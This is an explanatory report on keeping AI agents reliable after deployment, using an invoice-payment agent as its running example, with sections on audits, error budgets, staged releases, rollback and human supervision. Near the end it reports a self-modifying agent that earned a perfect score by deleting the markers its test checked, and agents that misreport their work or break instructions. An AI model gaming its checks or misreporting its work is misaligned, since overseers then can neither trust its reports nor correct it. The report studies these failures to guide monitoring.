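Random audits are also poor at finding rare failures. If the agent mishandles one unusual invoice a week, a 10% sample will include such an invoice about once in ten weeks, and one error won't trigger the alarm. The company can't wait for a random sample to catch a forged $200,000 invoice, so it can also check every payment above a certain amount. It should keep those checks out of the CUSUM score, because large invoices may have a different error rate and adding them could raise the score when nothing has changed.

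### When the right answer comes late or not at all

An auditor can see at once that a $4,000 payment needed approval, but a good forgery may look genuine to the auditor as well as the agent, and the company then learns of it only when the real supplier asks for its money. Solozobov gives a typical delay of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. If the invoice company learns about fraud after 90 days, evidence of a rise in errors starts to reach the CUSUM test about 13 weeks after the rise begins. At 30 extra errors a week, the agent will have made nearly 400 extra errors before the first one counts towards an alarm.

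A company shouldn't count cases as correct before it knows their outcomes. If it records every payment as good until somebody complains, the most recent weeks will always look better than earlier ones. It can avoid this by comparing payments after the same length of time, for example by counting the frauds discovered within 30 days of each payment for January and for February. This gives an early but incomplete signal, provided that frauds come to light about as quickly as before.

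Complaints are an incomplete record of an automation's errors because people who benefit from an error are less likely to report it. A supplier whose valid invoice the agent rejected will probably complain, but a supplier that was paid twice may not. If the company relies on complaints, it could conclude that the agent's only fault is being too cautious and loosen the agent's checks, which would lead to more double payments. A random audit avoids this bias because the choice of cases doesn't depend on who would complain.

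### What monitoring costs

To audit a decision, a company needs records that let someone reconstruct it. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) use the example of a bank whose agents check new clients. They argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive, and that the records are spread among companies that don't share them. They recommend logging less detail and concentrating on the agents that could do the most harm.

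The invoice company might keep the invoice, the decision and the versions of the prompt and model for every case, but a full record of the agent's steps for only one case in ten. That is enough for random audits, but if a supplier reports a double payment six months later, there is a 90% chance that the company has no full record of the agent's steps for that invoice.

Automatic checking also costs money. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic reduced the extra computing cost of its classifiers, which look for violations of its usage policies, from 23% to about 1%. It ran a light check on all traffic and used the expensive check only on what the light one flagged. The same arrangement could work for invoices with strange layouts or unusual amounts, but it wouldn't help with the $4,000 payments, because they look ordinary and the light check would pass them. To catch some of them, the company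 could also send a small random share of unflagged invoices to the expensive check, as long as that check uses the current limit.

Srikumar and Nguyen compare the work of people who respond to these alarms with cybersecurity, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. A person who reviews an agent's decisions also needs to know the subject well enough to tell a defensible judgement from a mistake, so the company can't easily give the job to whoever is free.

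If an audit takes six minutes, 100 a week take ten hours. Doubling the number of audits would halve the delay before a CUSUM alarm, preventing about 37 errors each time the error rate rises from 2% to 5%. If that happens four times a year, the extra audits take 520 hours and prevent about 150 errors, or one for every three and a half hours of work. That would be worth doing if the errors are payments to forgers that the company will never get back, but not if they are late payments that a clerk can correct in ten minutes.

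## Which reliability-engineering practices limit the damage?

After an alarm alerts the invoice company that its agent is making more errors, wrong payments keep going out until somebody acts. Companies that run large online services have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because they constantly change software that has to keep working. In Google's approach, called site reliability engineering (SRE), software engineers run the service and agree in advance how often it may fail. Google developed these practices for services such as search and email, where a failure usually causes an error message or a slow page. An agent can make a wrong payment and report success, so some of the practices suit it better than others.

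### A budget for errors

Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines a service level indicator as a quantitative measure of some aspect of a service, such as the share of requests that succeed. A service level objective is a target for that measure. The error budget is the failure the target allows, or 1 minus the objective. Google advises against a target of 100% because it makes a service expensive to run and slow to improve.

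Suppose the invoice company's objective is to handle 97% of invoices correctly. With 1,000 invoices a week, its error budget is 30 errors. The agent makes 20 a week at launch, which is within the budget. If its error rate rises to 5%, it makes 50 a week and exceeds the budget.

The team should decide beforehand what it will do when the error budget runs out. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out such a policy for a mobile game, counting errors over the previous four weeks. For the invoice agent, the four-week budget would be 120 errors, and it normally uses 80. Once the error rate rises to 5%, each new week of 50 errors replaces an old week of 20, so the total grows by 30 a week and passes 120 after about nine days. Under the policy, the team then stops all releases except security fixes and top-priority repairs. If its own mistake caused the errors, it must also work on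 reliability.

Suppose the team repairs the agent after two weeks, when the total is 140. The four-week window still includes days from those two bad weeks, so the freeze lasts another 19 days. The team can use this time to find out how the fault got through.

A team can also act before the budget runs out. In an example from Google Cloud, an automatic alert comes first, and then the reliability engineers ask the developers for help. The engineers block releases only when the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the cause.

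The invoice company doesn't know about all its errors, so it has to estimate how many there are. If it audits 100 invoices a week, its four-week budget allows 12 errors among the 400 audited invoices. Even at the normal 2% error rate, the count will exceed 12 by chance in about 6% of four-week periods, and the team will then stop its releases although the error rate hasn't risen.

A freeze works well at Google because Google's own changes cause most of its outages, roughly 70% according to Thurgood. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* attributes 37% of outages from 2010 to 2017 to new program versions and 31% to new settings, compared with 9% to changes in user behaviour and 5% to changes by service providers.

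A freeze on changes often wouldn't help the invoice agent, because its errors can rise even when nobody has touched it. If the finance director lowers the approval limit, for example, a freeze would only keep the outdated rule in place. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* exempts urgent fixes from the freeze if they address the cause of the errors, and the invoice company would probably need this exemption more often than Google does.

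A simple count also treats a payment one day late and a forged $200,000 invoice as one error each. Google suggests separate objectives for users with different needs, and the company could do the same for errors with different costs.

### When the agent hands over to a person

An operating domain is the set of stated conditions under which a system may act on its own. When a case falls outside those conditions, a person takes over. This mainly protects against domain change and edge cases, because the company only has to state what the agent has proved it can handle, not predict everything else that might arrive.

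The invoice agent's domain might be invoices in dollars that list one purchase order, come from a known supplier and name that supplier's usual bank account. An ordinary program should check these conditions against the company's records where possible, because a model that misreads an invoice may also misjudge whether it is allowed to pay that invoice.

In the earlier example of covariate shift, the agent got 1% of ordinary invoices and 21% of freelancers' invoices wrong. The company could exclude freelancers' invoices from the agent's operating domain and send them to a clerk.

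| Freelancer invoices a week | Agent errors if it handles everything | Agent errors if freelancers go to a clerk | Clerk's work at 10 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 20 | 9.5 | 8 hours |
| 150 | 40 | 8.5 | 25 hours |

The rise in freelancers now triples the clerk's work, which the clerk will certainly notice, instead of doubling the agent's errors, perhaps without anyone noticing.

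Google uses this approach for its own operations agents. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes AI Operator, an agent that investigates alerts from Google's systems. It repairs minor incidents on its own but needs a person's approval for critical operations. If it can't find the cause, or the situation is outside its safe boundaries, it hands the incident and a record of its investigation to an engineer. A separate program checks each proposed action and can require human approval when the risk looks unusually high. The agent has worked on thousands of incidents, but the paper doesn't give its success rate.

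A company can limit what an agent is allowed to do without dictating how it does each task. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the ride-hailing company Lyft sends sensitive fraud and safety cases to people but doesn't script every step its agents take. A Lyft engineer argued that a rigid script can stop an agent from handling situations its developers didn't anticipate.

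An operating domain is less useful against task drift. A $4,000 invoice from a regular supplier meets every condition above, even after the approval limit has fallen to $3,000. The company could make the agent's permission to pay expire unless the finance director confirms the rules every quarter. If the limit changes at a random point in the quarter, the agent will make 60 wrong payments a week for an average of six and a half weeks, or 390 in total. Confirming the rules every month would cut this to about 130.

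### Fixed versions and tests from past failures

Teams can guard against changes in the surrounding software by testing them before adopting them. Google's *Canarying Releases* lists reproducible builds among its principles, meaning that the same source code should give the same program this week as last week. The invoice company can apply this idea by recording the exact version of the model, the prompt and every code library, and changing them only on purpose.

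In the earlier example, an agent had 20 dependencies that each broke once in five years on average, so it had a 1.8% chance of a year without a break. If the company could freeze the versions of 15 of them, the chance would rise to 37%. But frozen software still needs security updates, and a company that postpones them for three years may have to make many changes at once. It also can't freeze somebody else's website, or keep using a rented model after the provider retires it. If it freezes a prompt, the rules in it can become outdated.

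When the company changes something, regression tests can show whether the change has broken anything that worked before. Google's *Testing for Reliability* compares these tests to "a gallery of rogue bugs" that once caused failures. After every repair, the company saves the invoice that went wrong with its correct outcome, and a new version of the agent must pass all the saved cases before it is used. Some cases need more than one invoice, such as the double payment for order 102, which the combined invoice and the repeated bill caused together.

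Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe testing AI Operator every night on a changing set of recent incidents. Its final answer counts as correct only if it matches the exact remedy, including the program and version to restore, so general advice to "rollback" isn't enough. To collect correct answers, the system suggests a description of the repair when an engineer closes an incident, and the engineer accepts or corrects it. The invoice company's clerk could record the correct answer in a similar way whenever they correct a payment, which would add tests with little extra work.

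The tests must also follow the same path as the real work. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a Calendar outage in which the tests followed a different path from real use, so plenty of testing didn't show how a change would perform. The invoice company would repeat this mistake if it gave the agent clean text in tests and scanned PDFs in real use.

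### Trying a new version on a few invoices

In a staged release, which Google calls canarying, a team deploys a change partially and for a limited time, then evaluates it. In Google's example, a faulty new version fails 20% of the requests it receives. If it receives only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail because of it. The remaining traffic stays on the old version, which serves as a comparison.

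For the invoice agent, 5% of the traffic is 50 invoices a week. A new version with the usual 2% error rate will make one error on average, and a worse version with a 5% rate will make 2.5. These counts are too small to tell the two versions apart in a week, even if somebody checks all 50 invoices. The table shows what happens if the company returns to the old version after a given number of errors.

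| Errors that trigger a return | Chance of rejecting a good version (2% errors) | Chance of catching a worse one (5%) | Chance of catching a very bad one (20%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 or more | 26% | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 46% | 99.9% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 24% | 99.4% |

A week is therefore long enough to find a severe fault but not a moderate one. After four weeks the company has 200 invoices, and a limit of eight errors would catch the worse version 79% of the time and reject a good one 5% of the time. The company could get the same evidence in one week by sending 20% of invoices to the new version. With either share, the worse version makes six extra errors on average before the company has that evidence. The smaller share is safer mainly because it limits the damage from a severe fault.

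Google describes another method, traffic teeing, which suits low volumes better. The new version receives a copy of every request, but the company acts only on the old version's responses. In the earlier example, the model upgrade fixed 12 errors a week and added 7, so the two versions disagree on those 19 invoices. If they agree on all the others, a clerk who checks the 19 will find all seven new errors in the first week. A staged release to 5% of the traffic would expose about one new error every three weeks. A language model may also give different answers to the same request, so the company should run the old version twice to see how many differences arise by chance.

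The copy of the agent needs its own copy of the accounting program. Otherwise, it may find the payment that the old version has just made and reject the invoice as a duplicate. Google similarly warns that artificial test traffic could lead a billing system to charge real customers.

If the company uses a staged release instead, it should assign each supplier to one version. Suppose the new version can record a combined payment under several orders, but the old version can read only the first order. If the same supplier's next invoice goes to the old version, that version may pay for an order twice.

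Neither method can catch a change that comes from outside. A new approval limit applies to all 1,000 invoices on the same day, whichever version of the agent handles them.

### Going back to an earlier version

Rollback means restoring an earlier version that worked. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) explains that Google assumes every new release may contain bugs, however carefully it was tested. Rollback is usually the quickest way to fix a company's own bad change, because nobody has to understand the fault first. The company only needs the old prompt, code and settings, and continued access to the old model.

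But restoring the old agent doesn't bring back money that the new one has paid out. The company should record which version made each payment so that it can find the ones it needs to check.

The old version may also no longer be correct. If the company installs a new model in March, lowers the approval limit in April and discovers a fault in the model in May, a complete rollback to February would restore the $5,000 limit. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem". A pull request is a proposed change to code, and a rollback can remove useful changes made since the fault appeared. The problem grows as AI speeds up software development, because more changes accumulate before the fault is discovered. The researchers recommend switches that turn off only the faulty part, and quick repairs that keep the later changes.

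The invoice company could keep its approval limits and exception rules in a table outside the prompt. It could then go back to an earlier model and keep its current rules, or switch off one bad exception without changing the other 39.

### Reviewing incidents

A postmortem is a written review of a failure. Google's standard template records both the trigger and the root cause. When the invoice agent first rejected a combined invoice, the trigger was a supplier's new way of billing. The root cause was the assumption, built into several parts of the system, that each invoice has one order. If reviewers had looked only at the trigger, they would probably have added another exception to the prompt.

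Under Thurgood's policy, a team must write a postmortem if a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week error budget. For the invoice agent, that threshold is 24 errors. If a supplier that sends 50 invoices a week changes its billing and the agent gets them all wrong, the incident passes the threshold in half a week. The company also needs a threshold in dollars, so that a single costly error leads to a review.

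Reviews can miss problems that are small but frequent. O'Reilly's *Tracking Outages* notes that Google writes postmortems only for incidents with a large impact. Thurgood's policy partly fills this gap by requiring the team to plan work on any class of outage that uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget. For the invoice agent, that threshold is 78 errors out of a budget of 390. The freelancers' invoices cause 10.5 errors a week from launch, or about 137 a quarter, so the team would have to plan work on them even though no single week looks like an incident.

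*Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) discusses major outages in which no single component fails. Its opening example is a day in 2019 when people mostly couldn't find places in Japan on Google Maps. Similarly, during the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's confirmation checks worked as designed, but too many cars used them at once. A review of such a failure has to examine how the parts affect one another, including how much work the people involved can handle.

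### Approving updates in advance

The invoice company can change its agent whenever it likes, but a significant change to an approved medical device in the United States can require a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This is a problem for AI software that needs regular updates.

A predetermined change control plan allows the FDA to approve future updates in advance, as part of its review of the device. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA's guidance for AI software recommends that a plan contain:

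- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with criteria that each update must meet;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control those risks.

Suppose a program looks for bleeding in head scans. Its manufacturer plans to retrain it on images from new scanners, and commits to releasing an update only if it finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a separate set of scans. An update that passes needs no new submission, provided the manufacturer follows the rest of the plan. The plan doesn't cover updating the program to find tumours as well, because that is a new use.

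The plans are optional. The FDA published final guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance is not legally binding, unlike the law that allows the plans.

The invoice company could use the same idea for model upgrades. The finance director might agree in advance that engineers may replace the model if the new one makes no more errors than the old one on 1,000 recent invoices and doesn't pay any of the known forgeries. The engineers would still have to test the new model, but they wouldn't have to wait for a decision when the provider announces a retirement date for the old one. Such a plan can cover only changes that somebody has thought of.

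### Failures that are hard to see or repeat

Classical reliability engineering works best when failures are visible and repeatable and most components are stable. Agents often fall short on all three.

For a typical web service, Google considers response codes and response times the best measures for judging a new release. These measures would not catch an agent that makes a $4,000 payment without approval, because it returns a success code just as quickly as before. Correctness is most of what an agent's owner cares about. Google recommends that all systems track it, but adds that this is "usually not an SRE responsibility to meet", because correctness often depends on the data.

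Error budgets and staged releases still work for agents if people count the errors, but the results then take as long as an audit. Google can detect a bad release and return to the old version automatically, whereas the invoice company may need several weeks to notice the same increase in errors. Thurgood's policy requires a team to work on reliability if it discovers that errors it had failed to count would have exceeded the budget. Under that rule, if the invoice company finds 200 old double payments, it should treat them as a budget failure even though its reports looked good at the time.

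Regression tests need more repetition, because an agent can give different answers to the same invoice. Suppose a repair leaves the agent wrong about a certain invoice 20% of the time. It will pass a single test 80% of the time, but ten in a row only 11% of the time. The company should require a minimum pass rate over several runs, which also makes testing more expensive.

Reviewing an incident is harder too, because an engineer who reruns the invoice may see nothing wrong. Google keeps a full record of each AI Operator run, including the agent's written reasoning. This record is valuable, but the reasoning isn't always a true account of why the model gave its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues biased models towards an answer, for instance by making "A" the correct choice in every example in the prompt. These influences almost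 never appeared in the models' explanations.

Operating domains need the least adjustment, because an owner can restrict what an agent does without knowing why it fails. An owner who is unsure about a new type of invoice can send every invoice of that type to a clerk today and investigate later, as long as the clerk has time.

### What teams do in practice

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studied how organisations run their agents. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and received 306 survey responses. They analysed the 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use.

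Most teams limited their agents' autonomy. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agent investigated software incidents and wrote bug reports for engineers but had no permission to change the systems themselves. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests.

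People also did much of the checking. In the survey, 74% used human evaluation and 52% used a language model as a grader. Respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% includes everyone who used human evaluation, though Pan and colleagues describe them all as relying primarily on it. Every interviewed team that used a model as a grader combined it with human review. Some sent low-confidence grades to experts and had people check a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

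Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no formal benchmark, which the study defines as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between live versions. Without saved cases and known answers, they would find it hard to run the regression tests described above.

Some teams kept old models running beside new ones because their prompts and tests were so closely adapted to one model that a newer one could break the workflow. The study cites only one of its 20 cases for this, so it can't show how common the practice is. Concern about upgrades also influenced how teams built their agents. Fourteen of the 20 used models without training them further, and teams explained that a specially trained model needs costly retraining whenever the underlying version changes.

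The percentages are less precise than they look. Every survey question was optional, so the 68% is based on 60 answers and the 74% on 31. Even if those 31 people had been chosen at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%. But Pan and colleagues recruited people through their professional networks, social media and events connected with the University of California, Berkeley. The interviewed teams were also mostly in the Americas. Pan and colleagues warn against reading the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

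The study also provides little evidence about which practices work. It mostly covers agents that reached production or a pilot, so it can't show whether failed projects let their agents take more steps or did less human checking. Short runs may have made these agents reliable, or cautious organisations may have chosen easier tasks.

Models have improved since 2025, and the limit of ten steps may already be out of date. In an article of November 2026, Lorica reports that DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, though people remain responsible for the final analysis. At Duke Energy, agents coordinate engineering simulations for planning the electricity grid, and engineers review the results and make the decisions. The article isn't a survey and gives no comparable percentages, and Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies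 themselves.

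## How much of the upkeep can be automated, and what is left for people?

The teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* relied heavily on people to check their agents, which takes up some of the time the agents are supposed to save. If agents could do this upkeep themselves, an automation might run almost unattended.

There is a good case that AI agents will handle much of their own upkeep. Older automations needed a rule for every kind of input, whereas a general model can read a type of invoice that nobody planned for and work out what to do. Providers keep releasing better models, so an owner can improve an agent just by switching to the latest one. A model that can write software can presumably also correct its own prompt and code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent repeatedly rewrite its own program, and its success rate on a set of real software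 problems rose from 20% to 50%.

This case is strongest for mistakes the agent could recognise from information it already has, and much weaker when the company wants something different from what the agent's instructions say.

### What newer models do better

An agent that succeeds more often isn't necessarily easier to leave alone, because the owner also needs to know when it will fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured reliability separately from accuracy, using 12 metrics in four groups to test 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from τ-bench, in which an agent serves an airline's customers, and GAIA, in which it answers questions by searching the web and working with files.

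| Group of measures | What it would mean for the invoice agent | Change in recent models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | The same invoice gets the same outcome every time | Little improvement |
| Robustness | The agent copes with a failed tool, a new date format or a reworded instruction | Already high for faults and formats, modest gains for rewording |
| Predictability | The agent is more confident about the invoices it gets right | Average confidence is more accurate, but picking out its own failures improved only on τ-bench |
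| Safety | The agent rarely breaks a constraint, and does little harm when it does | Far fewer violations |

To measure the consistency of outcomes, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and recorded p, the share of runs that succeeded. The score is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task is equally accurate but scores only (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. The difference matters for upkeep because, if the invoice agent always fails on the same types of invoice, the company can write a rule for them or send them to a clerk. If it fails on different types from run to run, neither remedy helps much.

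Overall reliability, an average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over 24 months of model development, while accuracy climbed steadily. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. (Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average because a good average can hide a rare disaster.)

Later models haven't changed this conclusion so far. The first version of the study, from February 2026, covered 14 models and found only "modest" gains, according to AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*. The revised version includes GPT-5.5. Princeton's *Agent*, the results page for that model, lists overall scores of 0.79 on one benchmark and 0.89 on the other. The model scored 0.95 and 0.97 for robustness, but only 0.61 and 0.84 for consistency. The study doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra.

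The overall score rose only a little, partly because robustness makes up a third of it and most models were already close to the maximum for tool faults and changed formats. Consistency also improved little, though it had plenty of room to rise. The study used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and 26 τ-bench tasks.

The result on predictability is a problem for any company that relies on its agent to hand over difficult cases. If an agent reports 98% confidence on every invoice and gets 98% of them right, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help anyone choose which 50 invoices a clerk should see. On GAIA, confidence scores from some of the newest models were worse at separating successes from failures than those from earlier models.

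Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable. They accept this for a model that never makes a mistake, but current models are far from that. None of the 12 measures involves a change in the rules, which is a further problem for the invoice company. An agent that pays every $4,000 invoice without approval, in every run and however the request is worded, would get full marks for consistency even though it was wrong every time.

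### Repairing rules from feedback

To repair itself after a rule change, an agent has to find out what the new rule is. *PolicyBank*, the paper that supplied the definition of the rule gap, tests how well a model can do this with some help. Choi and colleagues examined airline and shop tasks in τ-bench that four leading models consistently failed. In some of them, the expected answer contradicted the written policy, and the researchers treated the expected answer as the required rule. There were three kinds of gap.

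| Kind of gap | Written rule | Required rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous scope | Travel insurance gives a full refund to airline customers who cancel for health or weather reasons | It also covers other legitimate unforeseen circumstances |
| Missing exception | A shop customer can exchange an item for a different option of the same product | A customer with a defective item can also get an identical replacement |
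| False dependency | An eligible airline customer who complains of a delay can get compensation if they want to change or cancel | They can get it whether or not they want to change anything |

After each task, the PolicyBank system receives feedback on whether the agent did the right thing and, if it didn't, what it should have done. A developer might give this kind of feedback while testing an agent. A second model reads the feedback along with a record of the task, then adds or revises an entry in a memory. Each entry covers one kind of action, such as cancelling an insured booking, and states the conditions under which it is allowed. The agent looks up the relevant entries during later tasks.

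Choi and colleagues then tested the agent on 30 variations of the failed tasks, 21 for the airline and nine for the shop. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded.

| Method | Gemini 3 Pro, airline | Claude Opus 4.5, airline | Gemini 3 Pro, shop | Claude Opus 4.5, shop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 1 | 30 | 31 | 47 |
| Synapse | 2 | 33 | 36 | 27 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 1 | 31 | 39 | 30 |
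| ReasoningBank | 23 | 45 | 64 | 45 |
| PolicyBank | 74 | 72 | 83 | 78 |

Among the earlier memory methods, only Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory had success rates near zero, and only with Gemini 3 Pro on the airline tasks, although the paper's summary reports near-zero success for earlier methods in general. Both learn only from successful runs, so they have no record of the failures that would reveal a gap. ReasoningBank, which also learns from failures, did better. The scores without any memory are also low, partly because Choi and colleagues chose tasks that these models had failed.

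The paper's headline figure comes from the same combination of model and tasks. When people wrote the missing rules themselves, which the paper calls a "human oracle", Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 90% of the time. PolicyBank therefore closed

(74 − 1) / (90 − 1) = 82%

of the gap between no memory and the human oracle. It did less well on a stricter test. The agent succeeded in all four attempts at a task 48% of the time with PolicyBank and 87% of the time with the human-written rules, so by that measure PolicyBank closed only 55% of the gap.

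Most of the improvement depended on the explanations. When PolicyBank received only a pass or a fail, the success rate dropped from 74% to 31%, and the agent never succeeded in all four attempts. An explanation can come very close to stating the missing rule, as in the paper's example that compensation should be offered "regardless of modification intent". Somebody who knows what the company wants has to supply that explanation, because PolicyBank doesn't find this out itself. PolicyBank then saves them the work of finding the faulty clause, rewriting it and applying it to similar cases, which is useful in a company with hundreds of rules.

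A person is also needed to catch bad repairs. After the agent wrongly refused an insurance refund, the first repair made the rule too broad, and the agent then allowed a cancellation that the insurance didn't cover. Further feedback led to a narrower rule that separated unforeseen reasons for cancelling from voluntary ones. In a live service, few customers would have complained about the extra refunds.

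When two documents conflict, it may not even be clear which is right. Rabanser and colleagues removed 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an audit had found errors in them, such as flawed answers. Choi and colleagues kept tasks in which the answer contradicts the policy and assumed that the policy was at fault. Each choice suits its study's purpose, but a model with only the policy and the answers could not determine which one the airline meant, so someone at the airline would have to say.

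### Experts who approve each correction

*Agent Gym*, from Google Cloud, gives experts a more direct role. Instead of explaining a problem to an engineer, the expert describes it to a language model, which proposes a correction rule with exact conditions. Omran and colleagues then have an ordinary program check the proposal:

1. The program confirms that the rule has a valid format and applies to the case that the expert complained about.
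2. It runs the rule on a sample of earlier cases to see which others it would affect.
3. If the rule affects cases it shouldn't, the model narrows the conditions, and the program checks them again, up to three times.
4. The expert approves or rejects the result.

Approved rules correct the agent's output after the agent decides. The original decision stays on record, and the company can switch off a bad rule without changing the agent. Checking the rules against earlier cases is worth doing, though it can miss rare side effects.

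Agent Gym also has a model that checks each decision against the company's rulebook, without needing a list of right answers. It reports a violation only if three separate checks agree, which reduces false alarms. But like the graders described earlier, it can't detect a wrong payment if its copy of the rules is out of date.

The paper reports no measured gains. Its evidence is a working open-source program for processing invoices, with tests of its components. This shows that such a system is possible, but not that the agent makes fewer errors or that experts spend less time on it. The current version also does not find rules that no longer apply to any invoice, track whether each rule's corrections are right, or merge rules that overlap. Omran and colleagues list all of these as future work, so for now somebody has to maintain the rules by hand.

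### Retraining, and tests that go out of date

Prediction models are easier to maintain automatically when the correct answers become available without extra work. The Perth hospital's records soon show which emergency patients were admitted, so a program could retrain the admission model on the latest records every week without human input. In the simulation described earlier, retraining this way kept the bed forecasts accurate.

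The invoice company has no such record. Its accounting program shows which invoices the agent paid, but not which ones it should have paid. If the company trained a new model on the agent's decisions, the model would learn to pay $4,000 invoices without approval. The company could train it on audited invoices instead, but people would still be supplying the correct answers.

Repeated training can also damage older skills. Ishmam and Marino's web agents got worse at one website design after further training on another. Continual learning is the attempt to keep training a model on new material without this kind of loss. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared training on example answers with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and receives a score. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting for the same gain on a new task. They attribute this to how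 little it changes the model's answers on that task. This is promising, but reinforcement learning needs a reliable score, and the invoice company would again need people to provide it.

A company that rents its model will more often let the agent store lessons in a memory, as PolicyBank does. This leaves the model's skills intact, but the agent can still learn the wrong lesson. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent that began to offer refunds nobody had asked for, because its memory linked refunds with good ratings. An invoice agent that learned from suppliers' satisfaction could easily start to pay too readily.

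A system that changes itself also makes its past test results out of date. Suppose the invoice agent has handled 10,000 invoices over ten weeks without paying a forger. By the rule of three, the company can be 95% confident that the rate of such payments is below 0.03%. But if the agent rewrites its memory every Friday, the current version has handled only the latest 1,000 invoices. From those alone, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.3%.

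Rerunning saved test cases after every change helps, as long as the agent can't edit the tests. In one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent was supposed to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' check used to detect these claims. This would not have worked if the check had run in a separate program that the agent couldn't edit.

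The invoice company could therefore let the agent propose changes at any time but release them only once a month, after testing them on recent invoices that people have marked. Known errors would last a few weeks longer, but the system would stay the same long enough to measure. Even simple automatic repairs need this kind of check, because SkillGuard's 60% repair rate counts skills whose text was corrected, not skills that worked when run.

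### The ironies of automation

People are left mostly with checking and handling exceptions. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control of industrial processes, explained why people do this work badly. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator needs more skill than before, because only the difficult situations are left, but gets less practice.

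Even highly motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens, according to research that Bainbridge cites. A clerk who watches all 1,000 of the invoice agent's decisions will see an error about once in 50 invoices, and after a while may well approve invoices without really looking. If the agent improves to one error in 500, staying attentive becomes harder.

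Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise an automated process usually learned their skills by running it by hand, but their successors won't have that experience. At the invoice company, the clerks who used to pay every invoice know which suppliers tend to bill twice. A clerk who joins three years after launch has seen only the strange invoices that the agent hands over. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

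There is some evidence that skills fade. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for finding polyps. In examinations done without the tool, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the difference.

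Other skills last longer. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and switched off parts of the automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even those with little recent practice. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were normally automated, such as keeping track of where they were. Supervising an invoice agent consists almost entirely of mental tasks like these.

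Newcomers may never acquire the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who couldn't. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who just had it write the code. The experiment covered a single session, so it can't show how the two groups would have compared after a year.

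Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. The invoice company can get much of the same practice from its audits. If each week clerks decide on 100 random invoices before they see what the agent did, they keep practising on ordinary invoices as well as strange ones, and the company gets its error count from the same work.

### What people who supervise agents report

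Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied supervision in practice by collecting 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums, many of them about coding, written between January 2025 and June 2026. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 reports of an agent carrying out a task in a way its user didn't expect, and sorted them into 23 types. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that an agent kept running without making progress. Another 13.0% were about agents that broke an explicit instruction, and 10.3% were about agents that misreported what they had done.

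The complaints changed over the 18 months. The share about agents departing from their instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21%, while a growing share concerned wasted time and money or agents that stopped too early. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions, so people gave them larger tasks. The figures are shares of complaints, so they don't show whether failures per task rose or fell.

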